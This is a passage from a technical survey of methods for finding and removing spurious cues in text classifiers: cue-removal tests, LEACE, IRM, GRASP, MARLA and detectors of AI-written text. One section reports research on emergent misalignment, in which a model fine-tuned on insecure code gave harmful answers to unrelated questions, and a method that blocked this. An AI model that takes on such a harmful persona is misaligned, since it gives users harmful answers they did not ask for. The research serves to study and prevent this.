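The cue-removal test did not confirm any of the cues found in film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in each of two collections, IMDB and SST-2, with average odds ratios of about 5. The patterns were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test on BERT, and removing them changed its predictions by less than a point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

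BERT may still use the word "excellent" despite this. An edit that removes the word but keeps the review positive has to leave other praise in place, and BERT can respond to that instead. The test therefore tends not to flag task features that a writer can express in many ways, which is useful, but for the same reason it could miss a spurious cue that takes many forms.

### Side effects of the edits

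A language model asked to change one property of a text often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues demonstrated this in *RATE* (2024) with a reward model, which scores the quality of a chatbot's answers. They planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The edited reviews scored higher, so it looked as if the reward model disliked texts that begin with a vowel.

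One solution is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property, then compare the two rewrites with each other. Neither rewrite has typos, and with this comparison the apparent effect of the vowel fell to almost zero. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and simply add to the score.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared originals with single edits, so their results may include such side effects. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that the label was unchanged in 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 MNLI pairs. The other five MNLI pairs were borderline cases that had drifted towards "neutral". Such drift could inflate the measured effect, because the probability of entailment should fall when a pair is no longer entailed. If it fell by 80 points in a tenth of the pairs, the average would drop by 8 points,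 more than half of the 13.2-point drop measured for word overlap. The HANS results give separate evidence that BERT uses word overlap, but most of the other patterns lack such support.

Patterns also occur together, and by default GPT-4o removed all the confirmed patterns in a text at once, so the drop in predicted probability attributed to one pattern can include the effect of the others. In CivilComments, the procedure found ten patterns associated with toxicity, six of which contain identity terms. Removing religious terms lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. Both models passed the test for all ten patterns. When GPT-4o removed one pattern at a time, BERT still passed for nine.

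Calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic, so the insult pattern, which has the largest effect, is arguably a task feature. The procedure can show that a classifier responds to a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should respond to it.

### Retraining with the confirmed patterns

The same code that detects a pattern can sort the training data into groups. For word overlap in MNLI, there are six groups, one for each combination of overlap level (high or low) and label (three in total). Ravuru and Srivastava drew the same number of examples from each group so that overlap no longer predicted the label. They combined the samples for all the confirmed patterns.

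Several remedies used these groups or patterns. The table shows three-run averages of accuracy on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, and of worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. The weighted product of experts also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

| Remedy | HANS, BERT (%) | HANS, RoBERTa (%) | CivilComments, BERT (%) | CivilComments, RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
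| Standard training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | No gain | No gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | 57.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 |

The weighted product of experts raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points, but from a low starting point. Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT also scored 65.0% on HANS, with standard fine-tuning alone. The training schedule may explain part of the difference. Ravuru and Srivastava trained for five passes in batches of 1,024, or only about 1,900 weight updates. Tu and colleagues found that BERT learns the counterexamples to word overlap late in training.

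On CivilComments, last-layer retraining reached slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human identity labels, so training did not require those labels. But balancing the groups also balances toxic and non-toxic comments, and that alone brought worst-group accuracy to 69.2% in the WILDS experiments. The stricter test of the patterns added little. BERT scored 70.7% with all ten patterns, and the difference from its score with the nine that passed the test was smaller than the variation between runs.

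### Why the best remedy differs between tasks

Last-layer retraining was the best remedy on CivilComments but did not help on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that this is because the cues are arranged differently. In CivilComments, the cues all point to one label, "toxic", and the encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so a new head only has to reweight existing features. In MNLI, the cues are word patterns spread over three labels, and a new head on a frozen encoder may not be flexible enough to correct for all of them.

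The reversal appears even when both methods are scored on the same measure. On the worst MNLI group, defined by label and negation, the weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 62.1% to 73.2%, while last-layer retraining lowered it to 37.9%.

However, Kirichenko and colleagues had retrained only the last layer and raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI by almost 9 points, so a frozen encoder does not fully explain the failure. They balanced a single cue and used held-out examples, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava balanced nine patterns at once and took the examples from the training data. Instability may also have contributed. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried a version closer to the original method, BERT's MNLI accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% over three runs.

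They also repeated the cue-removal test on the retrained BERT models. Last-layer retraining reduced the average effect of the confirmed MNLI patterns by 62%, and the product of experts reduced it by 52%, but only the product of experts improved the HANS score. So a classifier can respond less to a cue without getting better at the task. Less confident predictions alone would also shrink the measured effect.

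### Erasing a cue from the features

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, changes the features themselves. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can predict a cue better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average feature vector is the same for texts with and without the cue. Their method makes the two averages equal in three steps. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the two averages, and reverses the rescaling. For a feature vector h with overall mean μ, the result is

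r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, and P picks out the direction to remove. Among linear edits that hide the cue, this one changes the vectors least.

Erasing gender from BERT's features worked fairly well on short biographies. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the erased features, the difference rose to 0.158.

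In the UNMASK experiments, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points and on SNLI from 80.1% to 62.6%. It improved BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 72%, compared with more than 97% for every other method. On IMDB reviews, where the erased patterns were sentiment words, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

When a cue correlates with the label, erasing the cue can also erase information that is useful for the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that screens CVs. Some professions employ mostly men or mostly women, so erasing gender also erases information about profession.

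An invented example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose each text has two features, each +1 or −1. The first depends on the label and the second on the cue, and they agree in 90% of texts. The average vector is (0.8, 1) for texts with the cue and (−0.8, −1) for texts without it. Making these averages equal removes the direction (0.8, 1) and leaves one usable number, the first feature minus 0.8 times the second.

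| Label | Cue | Share of texts (%) | Remaining number |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 45 | 0.2 |
| + | − | 5 | 1.8 |
| − | + | 5 | −1.8 |
| − | − | 45 | −0.2 |

The label still determines the sign of the remaining number, but in 90% of texts that number is now close to zero. If both features contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first feature alone gives the right label 98% of the time before erasure, while the remaining number gives it only 66% of the time afterwards.

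The cue has not disappeared either, because among texts with a positive label, the number is 0.2 with the cue and 1.8 without it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that whenever a two-valued cue and a two-valued label are correlated, hiding the cue across all texts either destroys the linear information about the label or leaves the cue detectable among texts with the same label. Their alternative makes the averages with and without the cue equal within each label. In the example, it would remove the second feature and leave the first intact. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, but they did not test it on text.

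Holstege and colleagues propose an erasure method that preserves the covariance between the features and the label. They also prove that if a developer refits a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, every method that removes the same direction leads to the same predictions. Their method can therefore help only when the developer uses such a penalty or keeps the old classifier.

### Comparison with word statistics

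It takes less work to look for cues by listing the words most strongly associated with each label. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments and retrained BERT's last layer in the same way as before. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with the top ten words and 68.2% when the words also had to pass the statistical checks, compared with 71.8% for the full procedure. The top ten words were all insults, so none of the groups involved identity. Using them still raised worst-group accuracy by 5.8 points over standard training, which supports the suspicion that much of the gain comes from balancing the labels.

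The full procedure's advantage also depended on the remedy, since the word list did better with a product of experts (69.3% against 66.0%). For all eight identities, the patterns from the full procedure made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones.

Word lists have a clearer disadvantage in MNLI, because no single word can represent the overlap between two sentences. Python code can, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot capture cues such as topic or style, which caused large losses in the genre and film-review experiments. They also confirmed cues only in BERT and RoBERTa, which they chose because earlier work had established which cues these models use. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so the results provide little evidence about current models.

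### Why good calibration is no reassurance

Developers sometimes judge a classifier by its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|.

A low calibration error is no evidence that a model isn't using a shortcut, as the style-only classifier of film reviews shows. On the original site, it is right 90% of the time. If it reports 90% confidence for every review, its calibration error is zero. On a site where the link between style and rating is reversed, it still reports 90% confidence but is right 10% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.8.

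Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this problem in five fine-tuned models on eight tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if it depended heavily on words strongly associated with the predicted label. For news topics, 92–97% of predictions were shortcut-based, but the calibration error was only 0.01. For hate speech, the share was similar, but the error was 0.36 to 0.48. Bihani and Rayz explain that the shortcuts mostly led to right answers on news topics but often to wrong ones on hate speech.

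Their definition of a shortcut is too broad to show that the models relied on spurious cues, because it includes words that are closer to task features, such as "President" for world news and "awesome" for positive reviews. Some of the calibration figures also look wrong. On SST-2, the reported scores imply an F1 of about 90 to 95 and a calibration error of about 0.45. To produce both, the models would have had to assign close to 50% confidence to almost every prediction, which is unlikely for fine-tuned classifiers. The calculation may have used the probability of the positive label instead of the predicted one. Hate speech detection also has two labels, so the same mistake could have inflated its calibration error and created much of the contrast with news topics.

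## Training against cues nobody has named

UNMASK needs a line of code for each cue, and group DRO needs a label for each cue on every training example. Two other methods are designed to weaken cues that nobody has described. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares several sources of training data and discards relationships that vary between them. GRASP, from 2026, looks for the cue in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights.

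### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data divided into environments, such as reviews from different sites or years. A spurious cue may predict the label well in one environment and poorly in another, while task features should predict it equally well in all of them. IRM therefore learns features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

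Enforcing this exactly is too expensive, so researchers use a penalty. Write f(x) for the classifier's score and Rₑ for its average loss in environment e. Training minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²].

The number w multiplies every score and is fixed at 1. The derivative measures how quickly the loss in environment e would change if all the scores were scaled up slightly. If it is zero, the scores are the right size for that environment. A positive derivative means the classifier is overconfident there, and a negative one means it is underconfident. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

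In an invented example, a cue matches the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other, while a task feature matches it in 80% of the texts in both. A classifier that uses only the cue is right 80% of the time overall, as is one that uses only the task feature. If both give their predictions 80% confidence, each has a total loss of 1.00, so standard training does not favor either. But the cue classifier is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, with derivatives of 0.139 and −0.139. At λ = 100, the penalty adds 3.84 to the cue classifier's loss and nothing to the task-feature classifier's.

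A classifier that scores every text zero also avoids the penalty. Only the ordinary loss, Rₑ, steers training away from this useless solution.

### Three origins for a cue

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM works regardless of how a cue arises. Their experiments with linear heads on frozen DistilBERT features, mentioned earlier, compared it with standard training. The tasks were to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, to sort news articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each experiment had two training environments, in which the cue differed in strength, and a test set in which the cue was reversed. They created the cue in three ways:

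- From the label: they inserted a word throughout each text, such as "moon" or "sun" in the book reviews. It matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other. They also changed 20% of the training labels at random, so that the original text would not predict the label too easily.
- From a common cause: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misrepresented this variable in 1% of the texts in one environment and 10% in the other.
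- From selection: they inserted nothing and only chose which texts to keep. Long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of the plot descriptions in one environment and 90% in the other, and the test set had only short romances and long thrillers.

| Origin of the cue | Dataset | Standard, cue as in training (%) | IRM, cue as in training (%) | Standard, cue reversed (%) | IRM, cue reversed (%) |
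|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label | Film plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | Book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Common cause | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Common cause | Film plots | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
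| Selection | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Film plots | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate in all nine settings when the cue was reversed. It was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate in-distribution, because it did not use a cue that still worked there.

With standard training, the model relied heavily on the cue even though its encoder was frozen. When the label-based words were reversed, the head trained on book reviews was right 11.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

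IRM's advantage over standard training depends on how reliable the task features are. When Grunenwald and colleagues raised the share of changed labels in the book reviews from 0 to 25%, accuracy with the label-based cue reversed fell from 41.2% to 6.1% under standard training but stayed near 67% under IRM. On news with no changed labels, standard training scored 80.7%, compared with 73.3% for IRM at λ = 100. IRM also worked better when the cue's strength differed more between environments, and it cannot detect a cue whose strength is the same in both.

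The evidence on common causes is less consistent than the table suggests. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on reversed-cue data, which a developer would not normally have. In that search, standard training beat IRM in every common-cause setting, across all three datasets, four noise levels and four values of λ. The accompanying text nevertheless describes IRM as consistently better. The search averaged over several cue strengths, which may explain why its results differ from the main results, but the paper does not discuss the difference.

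### Biographies and actor names

The inserted words were artificial, so Grunenwald and colleagues also used an association found naturally in biographies. They paired a profession held mostly by men with one held mostly by women, such as physician and nurse. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the more common gender for their profession, while nobody in the test set did. The classifier had to infer gender from names, pronouns and similar clues.

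Across ten pairs, average accuracy was 43.4% with standard training and 78.8% with IRM. The gain averaged 43.9 points for professions with similar biographies and 26.9 points for dissimilar ones, probably because gender is more useful to a classifier when little else separates the professions. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is no better than guessing. Grunenwald and colleagues changed a quarter of the training labels at random to make gender competitive with the vocabulary of each profession, so the results exaggerate how much a classifier would rely on gender in ordinary biographies.

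Actor names were a harder test for IRM. Eshuijs and colleagues had used them to trace a cue through GPT-2's attention heads. Grunenwald and colleagues used that team's procedure to pair Morgan Freeman's name with positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. The names appeared in 5% of the training reviews. They matched the label in all of those reviews in one environment and in 85% of them in the other.

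| Test reviews | Standard training (%) | IRM, λ = 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| With the matching actor | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| With the misleading actor | 57.4 | 67.1 |

IRM made the classifier less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on ordinary reviews. A misleading name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, but it raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points, an overcorrection not visible in the average. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) raised accuracy over all three kinds of test review combined from 73.9% to 74.5%, but left most of the sensitivity in place.

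### Why naturally occurring environments help less

Earlier results with natural shifts were less encouraging. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the WILDS researchers found no consistent advantage for IRM over standard training, and another group saw little benefit when it used MNLI's genres as environments.

The choice of environments probably explains part of this. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all the MNLI genres under the same procedure, so negation may predict contradiction about equally well in fiction and in telephone calls. In that case the penalty would not detect that cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) shows that IRM can fail when the training environments are not diverse enough. It also shows that the practical penalty can lead to worse generalisation than standard training, and that it is very sensitive to which examples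 are sampled.

Environments can also differ in ways that make IRM discard useful information. When label frequencies differ between environments (label shift), the best classifier differs too, even though the task features are just as informative. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the label frequencies constant.

Even environments built around a known cue do not guarantee a large gain. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) fully fine-tuned BERT on such environments. For SNLI, they trained a model on the hypotheses alone and sorted the examples by whether it predicted the right label. They mixed these examples so that the hypothesis pointed to the right label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

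On test examples where the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label, IRM raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 65.1%. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.4% where the hypothesis pointed to the right label, and from 84.5% to 82.6% where it was uninformative. With word overlap as the cue in MNLI, the gain of 1.5 points was smaller than the variation between runs. On HANS, IRM did worse than standard training.

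Dranker and colleagues also inserted an artificial token that matched the SNLI label 70% or 90% of the time. When tested with the token always wrong, BERT scored 79.2% after standard training and 83.5% after IRM, compared with 88.9% for a model that had never seen the tokens. Standard training lost much less accuracy here than in most of the experiments with frozen features. BERT can classify SNLI with about 90% accuracy from the sentences alone, so it gained less from relying on a token that was right 80% of the time on average. The newer study removed this protection by changing labels at random.

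IRM worked better when the cue was common and strong and the training set was large. With less data, some runs performed near chance even on the training examples. Dranker and colleagues attribute this to the useless solution that IRM's penalty permits.

On CivilComments, IRM's gain is also hard to separate from the effect of balancing the labels. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave IRM annotations for one identity at a time. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 63.6–67.0%, compared with 48.0% for standard training. Retraining the head with balanced labels, and without identity annotations in training, reached 61.5–63.1% across the three identities.

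### Blocking the dominant direction

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRASP, a method that does not need environments. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues developed it for generative models that acquire an unwanted trait from narrow training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the training data presented the same code as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore treat the malicious persona behind the examples as a spurious cue that the dataset's builders had tied to the coding task.

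GRASP has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model once with LoRA in the usual way.
2. For each weight matrix that LoRA changed, take the total change ΔW and find its strongest pair of directions, u and v. The vector v is a pattern in the layer's input, and u is what the change adds to the output in response. Keep u and v and discard the fine-tuned weights.
3. Fine-tune the original model again. At every step, remove the part of each matrix's gradient G that lies along this pair:

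G ← G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ.

The second run can then change the model in any way except along the blocked pair. Unlike LEACE, which erases a cue from the features, GRASP leaves the pretrained model's use of the direction intact and only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it.

The method assumes that the strongest direction is the cue. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suppose that the cue pushes the weights the same way in every training example, while a complex task pushes them in many different ways. They also suppose that the pretrained model does not expect the cue to accompany the task, so learning this association takes large weight changes. If u_S and v_S are the cue's true directions, they prove that

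|u · u_S| · |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − ε,

where a is the average strength of the cue's push, m is the size of the average task push, r is the number of directions over which the task is spread, and ε shrinks as the training set grows. The left side is 1 when GRASP has found the cue exactly. Ignoring ε, a cue five times as strong as a task spread over 16 directions gives a bound of 0.9. If the two are equally strong and the task is spread over four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

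### Results on generated text

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three text-generation tasks and no classification tasks.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
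| Right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The insecure-code result, with a 32-billion-parameter model, is the strongest. Most of the 59.1% were incoherent answers, and excluding them lowers the share to 4.0%. GRASP eliminated both the incoherent answers and the coherent misaligned ones. The task was to produce vulnerable code, and the model still did so almost as often as after ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier method that used a labelled direction left 0.5% of coherent answers misaligned and reduced the task score to 84.8%.

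The other two experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the medical experiment, the reduction was only about 15 answers out of 800. In the financial one, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time before any fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The financial answers were more substantive after GRASP than after ordinary LoRA, but both scores were well below the pretrained model's 1.69. Training on Reddit posts had made the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn.

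The strongest direction accounted for about 60% of the variance in the weight changes in the medical experiment and 63% in the financial one. This shows that one direction dominated, but not that it represented the cue. Blocking it reduced the unwanted behaviour and mostly preserved performance on the task, which is better evidence that it did.

### When the task is the dominant direction

GRASP always blocks the strongest direction, whether or not its assumptions hold. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply when the cue is weak, and they advise developers to inspect the direction and judge whether it is worth removing. If developers skip this check, the second run can lose a task feature.

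The earlier film review example illustrates this with a linear classifier that has one weight for praise and one for style. Style matches the label in 90% of reviews on the original site and 10% on the reversed site. Standard training gives each feature a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. If praise matches the label in 85% of reviews, the weights are 1.73 for praise and 2.20 for style. Blocking this combination leaves only weights at right angles to it, in the ratio 2.20 to −1.73, so praise now determines every prediction. If praise matches in 95% of reviews, the first weights are 2.94 and 2.20, and after the same step style determines every prediction.

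| Praise matches the label | Standard, original site (%) | Standard, reversed site (%) | Direction blocked, original site (%) | Direction blocked, reversed site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 85% of reviews | 90 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| In 95% of reviews | 95 | 95 | 90 | 10 |

In the second row, blocking the dominant direction makes a robust classifier follow the cue. The effect would be less extreme in a real network, which has many more directions. But the assumption that the task is widely spread is less plausible for a two-label classifier than for financial advice, because every training example pushes the classifier's output towards one of the same two answers. GRASP should work better for a lie detector whose training data link lying to an emotional tone than for a topic classifier with a weak cue, because lying was among the weakest features in the feature-strength contests.

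### Other low-rank methods

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) modifies LoRA to separate useful from irrelevant information. It replaces one of LoRA's two small matrices with an encoder that produces two sets of numbers. The model uses one set for the task. The other only helps to reconstruct the layer's input, and a penalty keeps the two sets apart. On three image datasets with spurious cues, worst-group accuracy rose from 54.8% to 62.0%, from 75.5% to 75.9% and from 40.0% to 43.3%. The last two gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The text experiments used ordinary benchmarks without a planted cue. Nothing in the design clearly pushes a predictive cue into the second set, since using the cue lowers the task loss.

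Gourabathina and colleagues keep the fine-tuned encoder fixed and correct the head. Their method, MARLA, runs the model on a held-out fifth of the training data and weights each example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label and γ controls the emphasis on mistakes. It then finds the few directions along which the weighted feature vectors vary most, and trains a correction restricted to those directions. GRASP, by contrast, takes a dominant direction of the changes in the model's weights and prevents changes along it.

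Without any group labels, MARLA raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 63.2% to 71.6% on CivilComments and from 66.4% to 69.7% on MNLI. The best competing method reached 69.9% and 69.3%. MARLA cannot help if the encoder does not represent the task features, or if the held-back data contain no examples that contradict the cue. It also gives more weight to wrongly labelled examples, because the model assigns their recorded labels a low probability.

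### What each method must be given

None of these methods needs the name of the cue, but each replaces it with another requirement.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What must be true of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Training data divided into environments | Its link with the label varies between environments |
| GRASP | Training data and a second training run | It dominates the weight changes |
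| MARLA | Held-back labelled examples | It causes mistakes that a few feature directions can correct |

A developer with data from a single source usually cannot use IRM unless a date, author or other record divides the data in a way that changes the cue. GRASP and MARLA can run on single-source data, but the developer needs test examples in which the cue and the task disagree to find out which of the two GRASP has blocked.

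## Detectors of AI-written text: what fine-tuning adds and what transfers

GRASP looks for an unwanted cue in the changes that fine-tuning makes. Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that the most harmful cue in detectors of AI-written text may instead come from pretraining, and that this cue may also work best on new data.

A detector estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text. Developers train it on human texts and on the output of particular models, called generators. New generators keep appearing, so people end up using a detector on AI-written texts unlike those in its training data. The label's meaning stays the same, but p(x | AI), the distribution of AI-written texts, has changed. The human texts may also change in subject or style, which is a separate shift.

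Smirnov's main detector is a fully fine-tuned ELECTRA model. Its training data include HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. The tests on unseen generators use two other collections, EvoBench and SemEval.

### A direction that exists before fine-tuning

The proposed cue is typicality, or how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is the average log-probability of its T words,

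(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

If the model gives each word a probability of 1/4, the average log probability is −1.39. If it gives each word a probability of 1/20, the average is −3.00, so the text is less typical.

Smirnov looked for typicality in the vectors of a pretrained encoder, before any fine-tuning. Among human texts alone, one direction tracks how predictable a text is to a separate language model. Its cosine with the direction from the average human text to the average AI-written text is about 0.79, so predictable texts already lie towards the AI-written ones.

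Let d be this direction, scaled to length 1, and h the vector of a text. Its typicality is s = h · d, and h⊥ = h − sd is everything else. With a linear head v, the detector's score is

v · h = s(v · d) + v · h⊥.

The first term is the inherited part, and the second is the residual. On unseen generators, the inherited part reached an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.86 and the residual 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Much of the information in the residual concerns which generator wrote a text, which is of little use when the generator is new. A Chinese detector gave a similar result, with 0.825 for the inherited part and 0.648 for the residual.

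A linear probe on the never-fine-tuned encoder reached 0.752 on unseen generators, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned detector. Measured from chance, the probe achieved

(0.752 − 0.5) / (0.831 − 0.5) = 0.252 / 0.331 ≈ 76%

of the detector's performance. Smirnov concludes that fine-tuning mostly amplifies a signal that pretraining supplied. The ratio alone doesn't prove this, because two classifiers can have similar scores and still get different texts right. It also leaves a real gain of 0.079 from fine-tuning.

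### Why a probe with 25 labels did better

Smirnov also reports that a probe trained on only 25 texts per class reached 0.893, well above the fine-tuned detector's score. The classifiers' training data differs across the comparisons.

| Classifier | Labelled texts from the test distribution | AUROC on unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on frozen features | None | 0.752 |
| Full fine-tuning, about 30,000 texts | None | 0.831 |
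| Probe on frozen features | 25 per class | 0.893 |
| Probe on frozen features | 50 per class | 0.929 |

Smirnov trained the small probes on labelled examples from the test distribution, so the generators were no longer unseen for them. When both methods had the same training data, full fine-tuning did better on four of five architectures. Tsou and colleagues' comparison of 300 hand-labelled tweets with 20,000 emoticon tweets had the same problem. The result shows that a few relevant labels can help more than thousands of others, but not that frozen features transfer better.

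A fairer comparison would give the fine-tuned detector the new labels too. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with RoBERTa-large in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. They first prepared LoRA adapters for rapid adaptation, then trained them on ten texts per class from a new subject domain. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, the share of AI-written texts detected rose from 58.8% to 62.5%. Averaging the adapted detector with the original, weighted by the original's confidence, raised that share to 69.0%. In a related test, using 5 or 50 texts instead of ten made almost no difference, so the preparation probably mattered more than the labels.

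### Is the cue really typicality?

Smirnov varied how typical texts were to see whether the detector's score changed too. Raising a generator's temperature, which makes it choose improbable words more often, led the detector to class as human 86 of 100 AI-written samples that it had previously caught. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers made them more predictable and raised their estimated probability of being AI-written by 0.15 to 0.21.

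In another test, Smirnov compared AI-written and human texts that were equally typical. AUROC on unseen generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the texts were matched on the encoder's own measure, s, but only to 0.83 when they were matched on how predictable they were to an outside language model.

This difference weakens the interpretation, because typicality is defined as predictability to a language model, yet holding that predictability constant had little effect. Smirnov regards the outside model as a poor proxy for what the encoder represents. But s may also include other differences between human and AI-written text, and holding those constant would make detection harder. Smirnov replies that the typicality direction is nearly perpendicular to the detector's decision direction, with a cosine of 0.10. Elsewhere the paper gives a cosine of 0.79 between the two directions, apparently using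 a different estimate of the decision direction.

### Formal prose is predictable too

Careful, formal human writing is predictable to a language model, as AI text is, so a detector that relies on predictability will flag it. An ideal detector would use the ratio p(x | AI) / p(x | human), but predictability roughly measures only the numerator. Suppose a formal essay is 100 times as probable as a casual post under both distributions. The two texts have the same ratio, but a detector that uses only the numerator scores the essay 100 times as high.

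How often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI-generated depends heavily on its threshold. The table shows the share of formal essays by native-speaking students that each of three fine-tuned detectors flagged.

| Threshold | ELECTRA (%) | RoBERTa (%) | DeBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70 | 67 | 73 |
| Catches 90% of AI text in the familiar domain | 6 | 44 | 18 |
| Catches 90% of AI text from unseen generators | 68 | 76 | 45 |

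At a threshold set to flag 1% of reference human text, ELECTRA flagged 40% of the essays, and the public detector chatgpt-detector-roberta flagged 56%. At its default threshold, ELECTRA flagged 33.5% of *New York Times* articles. The last row of the table combines a new generator with human texts from a different collection. When the AI and human texts came from the same domain, a threshold that caught 90% of the AI text flagged only 13% of the human texts.

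### Attempts to remove the bias

Smirnov tried to reduce these false alarms without losing detection of unseen generators. Erasing the typicality direction with LEACE preserved detection but raised the share of formal essays flagged by 10.7 points. On DeBERTa, IRM and similar methods lowered that share from 69% to 63% but raised the share of *New York Times* articles flagged from 34% to 77%. On RoBERTa, they did not reduce the bias, and they cut the share of AI text caught at a 5% false-alarm rate from 87% to 10%.

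Penalising any correlation between the detector's score and the text's predictability lowered RoBERTa's AUROC on unseen generators from 0.89 to 0.04. A detector with no signal would have an AUROC of 0.5. At 0.04, the detector ranks the human text as more AI-like in 96% of pairs of one human and one AI text, so the penalty seems to have reversed the cue instead of removing it. Smirnov treats the drop as a loss of transfer, but it is weak evidence that detection must fail without typicality.

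Smirnov also compares 56 published detectors and finds a correlation of −0.85 between fairness to formal writers and performance on unseen generators. The analysis leaves out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures, and this exclusion can create or exaggerate a negative correlation.

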